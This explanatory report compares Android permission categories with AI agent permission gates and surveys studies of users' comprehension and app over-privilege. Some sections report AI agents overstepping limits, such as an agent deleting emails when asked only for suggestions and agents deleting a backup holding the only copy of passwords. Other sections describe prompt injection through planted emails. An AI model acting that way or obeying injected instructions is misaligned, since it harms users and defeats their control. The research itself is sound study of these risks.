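# Do coarse permission categories capture what makes an AI agent's action harmful?

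## What is a permission category, and when could it track harm?

Software permissions are rules about what a program may do on a person's behalf, such as reading the address book, switching on the camera, deleting a file or sending a message. Nobody can write a separate rule for every possible action, so designers attach each rule to a *permission category*, a label such as "send messages" that covers many actions. A *gate* is the mechanism that applies the rule by allowing an action, blocking it or asking the user first. Smartphones made this arrangement familiar to the public from about 2008, and the makers of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks by operating other software) have since adopted a very similar one.

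People mostly want gates to protect against harm, but a category's label doesn't show whether an action is harmful. "Send messages" covers both a birthday greeting and a customer list sent to a competitor. Categories might still track harm well enough to be useful. How well they track it is largely an empirical question, but part of the answer is arithmetic that requires only clear definitions of a category and a mistake.

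### How Android does it

The most studied case is Android, Google's phone operating system. Each app runs in a *sandbox*, an enforced boundary on the files, network and other resources it can reach. *Evolution of Android's Permission-based Security Model and Challenges* (Solanki, Laxmi and Gaur, 2026) explains that Android separates apps by running them under different user IDs, much as an office computer keeps two employees' files apart. A permission lets an app reach a resource outside its sandbox.

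The developer first declares the permissions the app requests in a file called the manifest, which ships with the app. Solanki and colleagues reproduce part of WhatsApp's manifest, with one line each for the state of the phone, the camera and the internet. The camera line contains only the name of the permission, with no field for what the app will photograph, when, or why.

How Android handles a permission request depends on how Google has classed the permission. According to Google's *Permissions on Android*, "normal" permissions carry very little risk to privacy or to other apps, and the system grants them at installation without asking the user. The Android Open Source Project gives changing the wallpaper as an example. "Dangerous" permissions give access to private data, such as the calendar, or more serious control of the device, and the user has to decide whether to grant them. A few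 especially powerful operations, like drawing over other apps, have their own switches in the settings.

Android has changed when users decide on permissions. In *A Look at SmartPhone Permission Models*, Au, Zhou and colleagues (2011) counted 75 Android permissions open to outside developers. Users saw a list of the dangerous ones at installation and had to accept them all or go without the app. At the time, Windows Phone 7 had 15 broader permissions, BlackBerry had 24 and prompted users while the app ran, and the iPhone effectively had one, for location. Since Android 6.0, apps have had to ask for dangerous permissions while running, and users can refuse one, keep the app, and change their answer later. Since Android 10, the dialog can also offer to allow access only while the app is in use.

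Once the user has answered, the operating system enforces the answer. *The Android Platform Security Model (2023)* (2019) states the principle that an action should happen only if all the parties involved consent, and that the system should otherwise block it. But they consent to a whole category, so the same calendar permission lets an app look up one dentist's appointment or copy the entire calendar to a server.

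*Permission groups* make the categories coarser still. A group is a set of logically related permissions. Google's example is that the permissions to send and receive text messages might belong together. Groups are meant to reduce the number of dialogs by showing the user closely related requests in one place. The settings screen is also organized by group, and typically shows a group as granted if the app holds even one permission in it. On some versions of Android, granting one permission has also granted others in the same group without asking the user again. The two text-message permissions are related because they use the same part of the phone, but they have rather different consequences. Receiving messages exposes what other people wrote to the user, while sending them lets the app act in the user's name.

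### What changes with an agent

An AI agent uses a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI system behind chatbots, where an app uses its developer's code. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) borrows a definition from the programmer Simon Willison: "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." The paper's running example is a user who wants next week's weather forecast in a spreadsheet. The surrounding program, the runtime, gives the model the user's request, some background and a list of available tools. The model answers with a *tool call*, a request for outside software to perform a single operation, in this case fetching the forecast. The runtime carries out the call and adds the result to the conversation, and the model produces the next call, perhaps to write the file. This repeats until the model signals that the task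 is complete or the runtime reaches its step limit.

Pirch and colleagues compare tools to system calls, which ordinary programs use to request services from an operating system, and the model to an untrusted user of that system. The comparison with phones is close but imperfect. An app's developer writes the code in advance and can, in principle, work out which permissions it needs. An agent's model chooses actions as it goes, so no one can declare beforehand what the program will do, as a developer could.

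Many agents find their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to outside software. Under the July 2026 specification, *Tools* (Model Context Protocol, 2026), an agent's software requests a list of tools from a server and receives each tool's name, description and expected inputs. To use a tool, the software sends back the tool's name with the inputs filled in, such as "get_weather" with the location "New York". The specification recommends, but does not require, that a human always be able to deny a call.

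A tool call consists of a tool's name and some inputs, and a rule that covers a whole tool depends only on the name. A more detailed rule could also check the inputs, such as the recipient of an email or the path of a file. Other facts may not be in the call at all, such as who owns a file that the agent is deleting, or whether the user wanted it deleted.

Unlike ordinary apps, agents are also vulnerable to *prompt injection*, in which an attacker diverts the agent from the user's task by placing instructions in content it reads. This works because language models follow instructions they find in content and can't reliably tell the user's instructions from an attacker's (Model Context Protocol, 2026). *Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) gives the example of an attacker who emails the user a script. When the user later asks for a summary of the inbox, the agent may run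 the script on reading the email. The attacker needs no new permission, because the agent can be made to misuse anything allowed by the categories the user has already granted.

### Allow, ask, deny

Agent makers mostly use three rules for a category: allow it, ask each time, or never allow it. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) reviewed 21 proposed permission systems and five commercial agents, and found that systems with a fixed menu of choices often use phone-style options such as "always", "once" and "never". Anthropic's Claude chatbot has "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked". The labels don't always match what happens. Michael and Roesner saw Claude create an email draft without asking, even with "Needs approval" selected.

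Anthropic gives the example of Claude Code, its agent for programmers, trying to run a project's tests. An *approval prompt* shows the command and lets the user approve it, reject it, switch to another mode, or approve it and stop being asked about commands that begin the same way. That last option creates a *standing rule*, a decision made in advance about every later action in the category. Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first one that matches. It enforces these rules itself, whatever the model has read or decided. Docker's *Permissions* describes the same three kinds of rule for another agent product, but in the order deny, allow, ask. A call that matches both an ask rule and an allow rule therefore triggers a prompt in Claude Code but runs without one under Docker's order.

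On top of individual rules, Claude Code has six modes that set the general level of supervision. In outline, from Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*:

| Mode | What runs without a question to the user |
|---|---|
| Manual | Reading files in the working folders, and a few other actions |
| Accept edits | Reading and editing files, plus common file commands such as move and copy |
| Plan | Reading, plus commands that an automatic reviewer approves, where available |
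| Auto | Everything, subject to background safety checks |
| Don't ask | Reading in the working folders and tools the user approved beforehand; Claude Code refuses most of the rest |
| Bypass permissions | Nearly everything |

Deny rules apply in all six modes. Auto mode, in which a second model reviews actions instead of the user, is now the default for sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor. The other five modes separate actions by category.

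### Permitted, authorized, harmful

Three properties of an action are easy to confuse. An action is *permitted* if the gate's rules let it through. It is *authorized* if it falls inside the *authorization scope*, the set of actions and targets that the user's request covers. It is *harmful* if it does damage to the user or anyone else. For any two of these properties, an action can have one without the other.

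An agent can have permission to do something its user hasn't authorized. In an example from *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), Emily asks her agent to look through her work inbox and suggest which messages she could archive or delete. The agent gives her the list, but it has already archived several threads and deleted a handful of emails. It was able to do this because it had access to the mailbox, even though she had asked only for suggestions. This was an *overreach*, an action outside the authorization scope. It did no material damage, since the deleted messages were promotions and Emily lost nothing important. Zhang and colleagues would say it still damaged her trust and her sense of control. They draw on the law of agency, where staying within the assigned scope is a basic duty whatever the outcome.

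The same permission can cover both harmless and harmful actions. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which a user casually asks an agent to tidy a folder of five files: two pieces of trash, two project files, and an old backup holding the only copy of a live system's passwords and keys. An agent with permission to delete files can delete the trash or the backup, and three of the four agents shown in the paper deleted the backup. A permission rule can also block a harmless action. If a user denies every command of Amazon's cloud tool and then asks the agent to list what is in storage, Claude Code will block the command, even if a narrower rule allows it, because deny rules have no exceptions.

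An agent's action can be authorized and still harmful if the person giving the instructions intends harm. Michael and Roesner point out that an agent that answers customers can't treat each customer's wishes as the limit of what it may do, since a customer could use it to act maliciously. They cite a report that hackers seized other people's Instagram accounts through Meta's support bot, which did what the hackers asked.

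Much of the recent research on agents measures overreach rather than harm. Qu and colleagues define an "overeager" action as one that the prompt doesn't authorize, explicitly or by implication, and that either changes something or reads from a list of sensitive places, whether or not it causes damage. Zhang and colleagues found that agents acted outside their authorization in 19.2% of 6,864 test runs. The prospect of direct harm seemed to make little difference, since on matched pairs of tasks the rate was 17.9% when the overreach would cause it and 20.8% when it wouldn't. A count of overreaches is therefore a poor measure of harm, though it's often the best count available.

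### What one rule can achieve

A gate controls only which actions an agent may take. People who set permissions by category hope that the blocked actions will be roughly the harmful ones. How closely can the two match?

Suppose a category contains *n* actions over some period, and a share *p* of them is harmful. A rule that always allows lets through all *np* harmful actions. A rule that always denies blocks all *n*(1 − *p*) good ones. A fixed rule has no third option short of asking somebody, so it makes at least

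*n* · min(*p*, 1 − *p*)

errors. That number is zero only if *p* is 0 or 1, which is to say only if every action in the category deserves the same decision. This is the test to put to any category, and some categories come near to passing it. Almost no change of wallpaper hurts anyone, so Android can allow them all. At the other end are commands that would delete critical folders, which Claude Code refuses to approve automatically in any mode unless the user has switched that protection off.

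Most useful categories sit somewhere between. Take 1,000 "send" actions, 20 of them harmful, so that *p* is 0.02. Allowing everything misses 20 harmful messages. Denying everything blocks 980 good ones. By the count of errors allowing wins easily, but a count treats a leaked customer list and a delayed lunch invitation as equals. So let *L* be the cost of letting a harmful action through and *B* the cost of wrongly blocking a good one. Allowing is the better rule when

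*pL* < (1 − *p*)*B*

which here means when *L* is less than 49*B*. Someone who thinks a leak is ten times as bad as a blocked message should allow, and put up with 20 leaks. Someone who thinks it a thousand times as bad should deny, and do without email. Each has picked the better rule and each still has a bad gate.

Asking moves the problem to the user, who has to make 1,000 decisions and find the one message in fifty that matters. Suppose each prompt takes *c* of the user's time and attention, and the user catches a share *d* of the harmful actions without refusing any good ones. Asking then beats allowing when *c* is less than *dpL*. If the user catches half, *c* has to be less than a hundredth of the harm. If the user clicks "yes" to everything, *d* is zero and the prompts take time and attention without preventing any harm.

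The other obvious option is to split the category. Suppose 900 of the messages go to colleagues and are all harmless, while the other 100 go outside the company and include all 20 harmful ones. The smallest possible number of errors is still 20, because most of the external messages are harmless too. But the split reduces the user's loss. With *L* at 10*B*, the best single rule was to allow everything, which loses 200*B*. With two rules, the user can allow the internal messages and deny the external ones, which loses 80*B*. A finer category can therefore be well worth having even if it comes nowhere near passing the test.

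Real actions are less tidy than this, but they present the same tradeoff. Tsai and Bagdasarian gave an agent 20 office tasks under two fixed policies. Under a policy that allowed everything except deletion, the agent finished 12.2 tasks on average, but the policy couldn't stop inappropriate actions such as following a planted email's instructions to forward sensitive mail. Under a policy that blocked every change to files or mail, the agent did nothing wrong but finished no tasks. The demonstration was small and the agent was fairly weak, finishing only 14 tasks with no policy, so the contrast matters more than the exact scores.

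*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test, in which three coding agents did jobs like restarting services and clearing out old files. Of the 360 actions the agents submitted for approval, 217 were within what the user had authorized and 143 were not. If all those actions are treated as one category, the best fixed rule gets 143 of them wrong, or 40%. That share is certainly higher than in everyday use, since many of the requests left the agent to infer its targets. When a request named the targets, the agents almost never proposed anything out of scope. So the same "delete" permission can have a *p* near zero for one request and a high *p* for another, depending on how the user phrased the job, which means *p* is not a property of the category itself.

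### Two error rates

Counting errors is awkward when one gate has handled more actions than another, so researchers usually report two rates. The *miss rate* is the share of actions that should be blocked that the gate lets through. The *false-block rate* is the share of acceptable actions that the gate blocks. Yang and colleagues write them as

miss rate = (out-of-scope actions approved) / (all out-of-scope actions)

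false-block rate = (authorized actions blocked) / (all authorized actions)

with authorization as the standard. Someone studying harm directly would put "harmful" and "harmless" in the same places.

Always allowing gives a miss rate of 100% and a false-block rate of zero, and always denying gives the reverse. Deciding by coin toss averages 50% on each. The two rates add up to 100% in all three cases, as they do on average for any gate whose decisions are unrelated to which actions are bad. Their sum is a quick check on whether a gate separates bad actions from acceptable ones. In the runs that Yang and colleagues recorded, Claude Code's automatic reviewer missed 13 of 24 out-of-scope actions (54%) and blocked 19 of 52 authorized ones (37%). Those rates add up to 91%, which, on samples of this size, Yang and colleagues couldn't distinguish statistically from the 100% expected by chance.

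Low error rates can also make a gate look better than it is when harm is rare. A miss rate of 10% and a false-block rate of 5% would be very good. With those rates, a gate checking the 1,000 messages in the earlier example would stop 18 of the 20 harmful messages and 49 good ones. Nearly three out of four of its blocks would be mistakes, and a user who notices this may well turn the gate off.

A category can fail the test in two ways. *Compositional harm* arises from several actions or permissions together when none of them is harmful alone. The Model Context Protocol project gives the example of a tool for searching email, which is safe or dangerous depending on what other tools the agent has. *Context-dependent harm* depends on circumstances that the category leaves out, such as the recipient, the owner of the data or the task. *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework*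 (2026) presents the same instruction to delete a file as legitimate in one setting and an attack in another.

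## Do phone users notice and understand permission categories?

A phone permission check that relies on the user's approval works only if the user notices the request and knows what the permission would let the app do. Researchers began measuring both in 2011, when Android still listed an app's permissions at installation.

People get permissions wrong either because they misread a clear label or because the label leaves out a fact they would need to judge the risk. Careful reading wouldn't prevent the second kind of mistake. Most studies counted the two kinds together, but their detailed results often show which was which.

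### Who looked at the warnings

The fullest early evidence comes from *Android Permissions* (2012), in which Felt, Ha and colleagues surveyed 308 Android users online and studied 25 in a laboratory. They recruited the survey respondents through advertisements in Android apps and asked what they had looked at before their last download. Only 17.5% ticked "permissions", while 71.1% ticked some kind of review.

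People tend to overstate how careful they are, so the researchers also watched some people in a laboratory. Participants used their own phones to find and install a coupon app, describing what they looked at as they went. The researchers introduced themselves as computer science students and didn't mention security. After each participant had passed the permissions page, the researchers asked what had been on it. Of the 24 people they could count, four (again 17%) had looked at the permissions, ten hadn't looked but knew the page listed them, and ten didn't know the list existed. Two of the last ten had taken the page for legal terms.

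Repetition probably explains some of this. About 90% of apps at the time came with a warning, and three of the ten people who knew about the list but ignored it said they used to read it. One woman had stopped worrying about location because so many of her apps asked for it.

Kelley, Consolvo and colleagues (2012), in *A Conundrum of Permissions*, describe users as more attentive than the laboratory observations suggest. They interviewed 20 Android users in Pittsburgh and Seattle, half of whom brought up the permissions screen before the interviewer did. Many said they read or skimmed it fairly regularly. But they were describing their own habits, so the laboratory observations are better evidence of what users do, while the interviews are more useful for learning what users believed. All 20 thought or hoped that Android screened apps before letting them into its market. Android didn't do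 so at the time, but users who believed it did had little reason to study a warning.

### What the quiz measured

To test comprehension, Felt and colleagues asked each survey respondent three of eleven questions, chosen at random. Each question showed a permission warning and listed four things the app might be able to do, along with "none of these" and "I don't know". One of the four was usually clearly wrong, and another tested finer understanding, such as whether permission to read calendar events also lets an app add them. Respondents could tick several options, and had to tick every right one and no wrong one for the answer to count as correct.

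Of the 302 people who answered all three questions, eight got them all right, or just under 3%. The average score was 21%. This was strict marking, and 53% of the answers contained at least one right option, so many people understood part of what a permission did. Some of what they missed also wasn't on the screen, as these examples from the survey show:

| Warning | What respondents got wrong | Did the wording give the answer? |
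|---|---|---|
| "Read calendar events" | 11% thought the app could also add events | Yes |
| "Directly call phone numbers" | 32% thought the app could charge purchases to their credit card | Yes, but the heading above it was "Services that cost you money" |
| "Read contact data" | 78% didn't know the app could also read their call history | No |
| "Read phone state and identity" | 77% didn't know the app could track them across other apps | Barely |
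| "Take pictures" | 82% didn't know the app could delete other apps' pictures | No |

The last row is an extreme case. Any Android app could view or edit the photo library without any permission, and the researchers themselves discovered this only after writing the question.

Respondents did significantly better on questions with a single right option. The calendar question had the highest score, with 46% of respondents fully correct, compared with 5% on the phone identity question. The 3% figure is therefore a rather poor measure of how well people read, but a better measure of how many knew what they would be agreeing to, which their consent depends on.

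### Headings and missing permissions

Felt and colleagues suspected that people might do better with an app they knew. In the laboratory, each participant picked an app they had used recently, read its permissions aloud and explained them. On average, participants explained 39% of the permissions correctly. Six of the 25 (24%) explained at least 70% correctly, which the researchers treated as competent. None of the eleven participants whose app could read their contacts explained that permission correctly.

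Much of the trouble came from how Android grouped the warnings. Each group had a short heading in large type, with the specific permissions in smaller type underneath. Participants described permissions too broadly 29% of the time, and all but three of those descriptions could be traced to the heading. The contacts permission came under a heading about personal information, and one participant concluded that the app could access their passwords. Several people thought that "Read phone state and identity" let apps listen to their calls, because it came under "Phone calls".

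These users overestimated the danger, which is also a problem. A user who believes that every app already has alarming powers has no reason to compare one warning with the next. The headings were still useful because they could reduce eight permissions to three warnings. Felt and colleagues recommended keeping them but changing the names and groupings. They also wanted Android to hide permissions with no clear risk and to describe possible harms instead of phone resources.

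Another test found a misunderstanding that better headings wouldn't fix. The researchers asked each participant whether the app they had just described could send text messages without their knowledge. Nine of the 25 answered correctly, which was no better than guessing. Eleven of the 21 people whose app lacked permission to send texts thought it could send them anyway. Two of them reasoned that internet access was enough, and four thought the permission to read the phone's state was enough. One of the eleven, who had some experience as an Android developer, didn't know whether texting was "a special permission that you have to add".

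His difficulty is understandable, because to know that an app can't do something, a user has to know that doing it requires a separate permission and that the app doesn't have that permission. The screen showed only the permissions an app requested, out of the 134 that Android 2.2 defined.

Kelley and colleagues found both kinds of mistake in their interviews. They showed people ten permissions under their headings and asked them to explain the permissions as they would to a less technical friend or relative. Nobody understood all ten, and most people repeated the words on the label. Nearly everyone knew that "read contact data" meant the address book, though a few were misled by the heading and thought it meant their own details. When explaining "read phone state and identity", most people didn't realize that a phone has unique identifying numbers, which advertising software often used.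 One participant thought "identity" meant his telephone number, while another guessed it meant his carrier and hoped it didn't mean his personal identity.

### Several permissions at once

A user who understood each permission might still not see what two of them allow together. An app with access to contacts and the internet can copy the address book to a server, although neither permission's label mentions this. In *PermissionWatcher* (2012), Struse, Seifert and colleagues argue that users need to understand how permissions depend on one another. Their survey of 113 Android users asked about permissions one at a time, so it didn't test that understanding. It found that 88% understood the permission to read contacts, 63% full internet access and 17% the permission to make phone calls.

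The contacts result is far above the 13% in the survey by Felt and colleagues. Some of the difference must come from the participants, since Struse and colleagues recruited through mailing lists for IT security and computer science students. But the quiz by Felt and colleagues also required people to know that the permission covered their call history, while 60% of respondents knew that it covered their list of contacts. How well people seem to understand the same label can therefore depend on how much of the permission's scope the test includes.

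None of these studies measured whether users can work out what an app could do by combining permissions. The closest evidence comes from one participant in the laboratory study by Felt and colleagues, who wrongly concluded that an app could send text messages by combining its access to personal information, phone calls and the network.

Struse and colleagues built an app, PermissionWatcher, that checked for combinations of permissions for users. Eight of its 13 rules required more than one permission. One rule flagged any app that could read contacts and use the internet. Another flagged apps that could start when the phone turned on, record sound and go online, and so could work as listening devices. A face on the phone's home screen looked worried if any installed app matched a rule.

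Among 1,036 users, 9.1% removed at least one app through PermissionWatcher. This is well below the 44% of survey respondents who had said they would delete an app after such a warning, but it shows that some people act on simple information. It's much less clear whether they removed the right apps. PermissionWatcher found something suspicious on 98.7% of phones and flagged about a fifth of all installed apps, most often WhatsApp. Some users deleted apps that others marked as trusted. The rules identified what an app could do with its permissions, but nobody checked whether the app actually did it.

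### The minority who understood

Some people did use the warnings well. Five of the 25 laboratory participants in the study by Felt and colleagues scored at least 70% on comprehension and had looked at permissions at least some of the time. Five participants could describe an app they had refused to install because of its permissions, including one who feared that a social network would post their exact location. Only two participants were in both groups, and two of those who had refused an app could explain almost none of the permissions on their own phone. In the internet survey, 57% said they had refused an app, but that figure is probably too high, partly because the question came straight after the quiz.

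A small number of informed users could still protect many others. Felt and colleagues suggest that they might do this by writing reviews, which 22 of the 25 participants read while choosing an app. Six participants had learned about permissions from reviews or news reports, and one of them hadn't realized that the installation page listed the same information. The people Kelley and colleagues interviewed also trusted ratings and word of mouth more than the permissions screen.

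The idea has practical problems, though. A reviewer could see which permissions an app requested, but Android offered no way to check what the app did with them. None of the five well-informed participants had formal technical training, and the researchers doubted that they could use the existing specialist tools. Such reviews may also be rare. *Can Systems Explain Permissions Better?* (Shen, Wei and colleagues, 2021) found that 14 of the 1,000 most helpful reviews of a popular free game concerned permissions.

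### Did prompts during use help?

Felt and colleagues advised against letting users decide on permissions one by one until users understood permissions better. Android nevertheless began prompting users for permissions during app use in 2015. A prompt is hard to overlook, and if it appears when the user taps a camera button, the reason for it is fairly obvious. But it contains less information about the permission, because it has room for only a short sentence about a whole permission group.

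People seem to think about permission prompts. Bonné, Peddinti and colleagues tracked the permission decisions of 157 Americans on their own phones for six weeks and asked for their reasons right after many of those decisions (*Exploring decision making with Android's runtime permission dialogs using in-context surveys*, 2017). Participants granted 84% of requests, but 49% of participants refused at least one. The most common reason for granting a permission, given in 68% of cases, was wanting a feature that needed it. In 41% of refusals, people said the app shouldn't need the permission. Users said they had wanted the prompt to go away in only 10% of grants.

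Immediately after granting a permission, participants minded the access 10% of the time. At the end of the study, the researchers picked apps that already had a permission and asked participants how they would feel about the app having specific data, such as the photos on their phone, rather than access to "storage". Participants were "not at all comfortable" in 29% of cases. Bonné and colleagues think that some users took the storage permission to mean that an app could save files, and only realized what else it allowed when they read the more specific question. That's plausible, though the later question covered a different set of decisions, including some from before the study, and people may object more when the question is hypothetical.

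A much larger study found that people were more than twice as likely to refuse a permission request when they hadn't expected it, though they still allowed most unexpected requests. Cao, Xia and colleagues (2021), in *A Large Scale Study of User Behavior, Expectations and Engagement*, recorded about 36,000 permission decisions by 1,719 people in ten countries and regions, each of whom took part for 30 days. Participants refused 16.7% of requests overall, including 12.2% of those they had expected and 26.9% of those they hadn't.

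The study also indicates that users know little beforehand about what an app needs. When Cao and colleagues asked people at installation which permissions an app would request, most of the requests they predicted never came. Predictions were most accurate for location, but even those were correct in only 20% of cases. In 68%, people expected a request that the app didn't make, and in 12%, the app made a request they hadn't expected. Asking for permission later helps, because 25% of the requests for which the researchers had both answers were unexpected at installation but expected when they appeared.

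Users may expect a permission request without knowing what it covers. Shen and colleagues tested this understanding in a survey of 180 Android users and 179 iPhone users. Each person saw four permission prompts and selected what they thought the app could do if they agreed. Only 6.1% got all four right. Understanding was clearly still poor, but the questions and marking differed from those used in 2011, so the results don't show whether it had improved.

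Respondents also still made both kinds of mistake. The camera prompt asked to "take pictures and record videos", and 37% misread it as also letting the app access their existing pictures. The Android prompt for the phone group asked to "make and manage phone calls", but agreeing also gave the app the phone's unique ID, which it could use to track the user. The prompt didn't mention this, and 76.5% of respondents didn't know it.

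On Android, 80.5% of answers about location were fully correct, compared with 8.3% for contacts. Shen and colleagues conclude, on thin evidence, that people are more likely to misunderstand groups containing more permissions. This would be directly relevant to whether coarse categories cause misunderstanding, but they compared only four group sizes, and the correlation wasn't statistically significant (*p* = 0.114). Users also understood the small call log group as badly as contacts.

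There is better evidence that adding the missing information helps. When the iPhone's location prompt offered a choice between "always" and only while the app was in use, 83% of respondents understood that "always" included times when the app was in the background. In a 2013 study, when the prompt had no such choice, as few as 17% knew that background apps could have the same access. The two surveys aren't strictly comparable, but the difference is very large. Users also made use of the choice once Android 10 introduced it, and two thirds of the location grants that Cao and colleagues recorded on that version were for foreground use only.

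Understanding a permission may also make people a little more cautious. In a second survey, Shen and colleagues invented three apps and asked 1,200 people whether they would grant each one a permission. Those who understood the permission agreed less often in five of six comparisons, and three of these differences were statistically significant. For example, when a ride-sharing app asked Android users for access to their calendar, 58% of those who understood the request agreed, compared with 66% of the rest.

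### Explanations from developers

An app's own explanation of its request might supply what the system's prompt leaves out. Elbitar, Schilling and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Explanation Beats Context* with 473 people and interactive mockups of 30 apps. Each app had four versions, which asked for a permission either at launch or when a feature needed it, with or without an explanation. Explanations led people to grant more permissions and feel better about their decisions, especially when the app asked at launch. Asking when a feature needed the permission also led people to grant more, but it made them feel better about their decisions only when there was no explanation.

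None of this shows that people made better decisions. Elbitar and colleagues measured whether people felt informed but didn't test their knowledge of the permission's scope. They also wrote the explanations themselves, after checking why each app needed the permission. Real developers benefit when users agree, and Shen and colleagues cite earlier research in which a significant share of explanations mentioned only basic permissions when the app was asking for more. In Shen and colleagues' own survey, 55% of iPhone users didn't know that the explanation in a prompt came from the developer.

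Apps also rarely gave good explanations for their requests. Of the 2,569 permission requests that Elbitar and colleagues examined in real apps, 16% had an explanation, and only about half of those said more than that the app needed the permission. In the same analysis, 70% of requests came at launch, before the user had done anything that would show what the permission was for. The true share is probably lower, since the automated method found launch requests more easily than later ones.

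In everyday use, Cao and colleagues found that people refused 7.1% of permission requests that came with an explanation and 15.4% of those that didn't. But some apps showed the explanation on their own screen and never triggered Android's prompt if the user chose "Not now". The researchers found 540 such refusals and left them out of these rates. They recorded only 1,804 explanations that led to an Android prompt, so including the 540 might erase or even reverse the difference.

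### Changing a decision later

In the study by Bonné and colleagues, users gave as a reason for 40% of their refusals that they could always grant the permission later. They are less likely to reconsider a permission they granted by mistake. Only two of the 20 people that Shen and colleagues interviewed checked their permission settings regularly, and eight said they never would. Prange, Knierim and colleagues (2024), in *I do (not) need that Feature!*, followed 132 Android users and found that people mainly withdrew permissions from apps they rarely used or where the permission wasn't essential to the app's main function. But when Shen and colleagues had their interviewees look through their settings, five soon noticed apps with access they hadn't expected, including one person who wanted to know why WhatsApp had their location.

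## Why do apps and agents end up with more permission than they need?

*Over-privilege* means holding permissions that a program's function or current task doesn't need. An app may have a good reason for a permission that surprises its user. WhatsApp, for instance, can use a phone's location to share it in a chat. Measuring over-privilege therefore requires deciding what the program needs. For a phone app, researchers can largely determine this from the code. An agent's needs change with each request, which makes over-privilege harder to measure and to avoid.

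### Subtracting what an app uses

An app's excess permissions are the ones it requests but its code could not use. For example, if an app requests access to contacts, the camera and the internet, but its code only calls functions for contacts and the internet, camera access is its one excess permission.

Finding *N* is the hard part because it requires a map from every system function to the permission that function needs. Google's documentation for Android 2.2 listed permissions for only 78 functions. Felt, Chin and colleagues (2011) built a fuller map in *Android Permissions Demystified*. They modified Android to record every permission check, ran automated tests that called as many system functions as possible, and noted which checks each call triggered. They tested 85% of the functions and found 1,259 that required a permission. Their results contradicted the documentation for six of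 the 78.

To find unneeded permissions, the tool Stowaway identified the system functions that a compiled app called, looked up the permissions those functions required, and subtracted them from the permissions listed in the app's manifest. When Stowaway couldn't tell whether an app was reading a data store or changing it, it assumed the app needed both permissions, so it probably missed some unneeded ones.

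About a third of the 940 apps in the study had more permissions than they needed. The researchers checked 40 of the 940 by hand. Stowaway, the tool used to detect unneeded permissions, had flagged 18 of those 40, and 17 of the flags were correct. It flagged 323 (36%) of the other 900 apps. The results are less certain for 105 of the 900, which selected the function to call while running, in ways Stowaway couldn't trace. Excluding those apps lowers the figure to 33%, or about 30% after allowing for false alarms.

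Of the over-privileged apps that Stowaway could fully analyze, 56% had one extra permission and 94% had four or fewer. Felt and colleagues took this as a sign that developers were trying to request the right permissions but sometimes failing.

### Mistakes and incentives

They could often work out what had gone wrong:

| Developer's mistake | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Confusing similar names | Of the apps that requested Wi-Fi status without needing it, 71% did need the similarly named permission for network status |
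| Requesting a permission that only another app needs | Of the apps with an unneeded camera permission, 81% opened the phone's own camera app to take the picture |
| Confusing related functions | Two apps only read system settings, which required no permission, but requested the permission to change them |
| Copying bad advice | A top Google result for one system message wrongly said that receiving it required a permission |
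| Using outdated permissions | 8% of over-privileged apps requested location permissions that Android had retired in 2008 |

Better documentation would have prevented many of these mistakes, but developers also had a reason to request too much. Android wouldn't automatically install an update that asked for more permissions, so a developer who might later want camera access was better off requesting it right away. *Curbing Android Permission Creep* (Vidas, Christin and Cranor, 2011) lists expected future use among the reasons for excess permissions, along with laziness and lack of understanding.

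Stowaway can't distinguish a permission requested by mistake from one the developer is keeping in reserve, because the app uses neither. The evidence for good intentions is mainly that most apps requested few extra permissions. That inference seems reasonable, although a developer with one specific plan for the future would also request only one extra.

### Categories larger than the need

Developers could not avoid requesting some excess permissions. Vidas and colleagues give the example of an internet radio app that only needs to reach one web address. Android had no permission for a single address, so the app had to request access to the whole network.

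Stowaway wouldn't flag this app, because the app requests internet access and uses it. The subtraction works on whole permissions, so it can't detect when an app needs only part of a permission. The figure of one third therefore counts only the excess that developers could have avoided under Android's existing categories, not the excess that the categories forced on them.

A broad permission also makes a narrow purpose look alarming. When Rovio added a text-message permission to the game Angry Birds, users were outraged. Rovio wanted to let players pay for things in the game by text, but the permission didn't distinguish a payment from any other message.

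Splitting a category reduces the unneeded access that apps are forced to request. Android had split Bluetooth into one permission for getting information about devices and another for changing settings. But the split also gave developers more ways to make mistakes. Felt and colleagues found that one function required the permission for changes even though it only returned information, and that an app with the permission for changes still needed the other one to read information. The confusion over network and Wi-Fi status also came from having two permissions where one might have been enough. Neither study measured whether finer permissions would reduce excess overall.

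Android's permissions grew in number without becoming much more specific. In *Permission Evolution in the Android Ecosystem*, Wei, Gomez and colleagues (2012) counted 103 permissions in April 2009 and 165 in December 2011. Most of the growth came from permissions that gave access to new phone features or gave more power to the apps that manufacturers preinstall. The researchers found only one possible case of a broad permission being split into narrower ones.

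### Permission creep

*Permission creep* occurs when an app or agent accumulates permissions faster than its need for them grows. Wei and colleagues looked for it in 1,703 versions of 237 popular apps, covering at least three years of each app's history. Developers added a permission 857 times and removed one 183 times. Changes in Android itself accounted for less than 2% of this.

New features can justify new permissions, so Wei and colleagues also ran Stowaway on every version. 19.6% of the apps became over-privileged as they added permissions, and another 25.2% were over-privileged from the start and stayed that way. Another 11.6% dropped their excess permissions.

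These figures may be too high. Felt and colleagues built Stowaway's map for Android 2.2, but one of the five permissions that newly over-privileged apps most often added was for near-field communication, the short-range radio used in contactless payment. Android introduced that permission after version 2.2, so unless Wei and colleagues updated the map, Stowaway would have counted even proper uses of it as excess. *How do Apps Evolve in Their Permission Requests?* (Calciati, 2017) raised a similar concern. It examined over 14,000 releases of 227 apps and found that requests grew and that many new permissions were unused at first, but a closer look suggested that incomplete information could bias popular tools' results.

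Apps may later use permissions that they didn't use at first. *What did Really Change with the new Release of the App?* (Calciati, Kuznetsov and colleagues, 2018) analyzed 235 apps with at least 50 releases each. Most of the code that used dangerous permissions appeared in a later release than the one that first requested the permission. Developers could have requested permissions early to avoid asking again, but an app that used location for one feature and later added three more features that use it would show the same pattern. In both cases, the app uses the user's data in new ways while its list of permissions stays the same.

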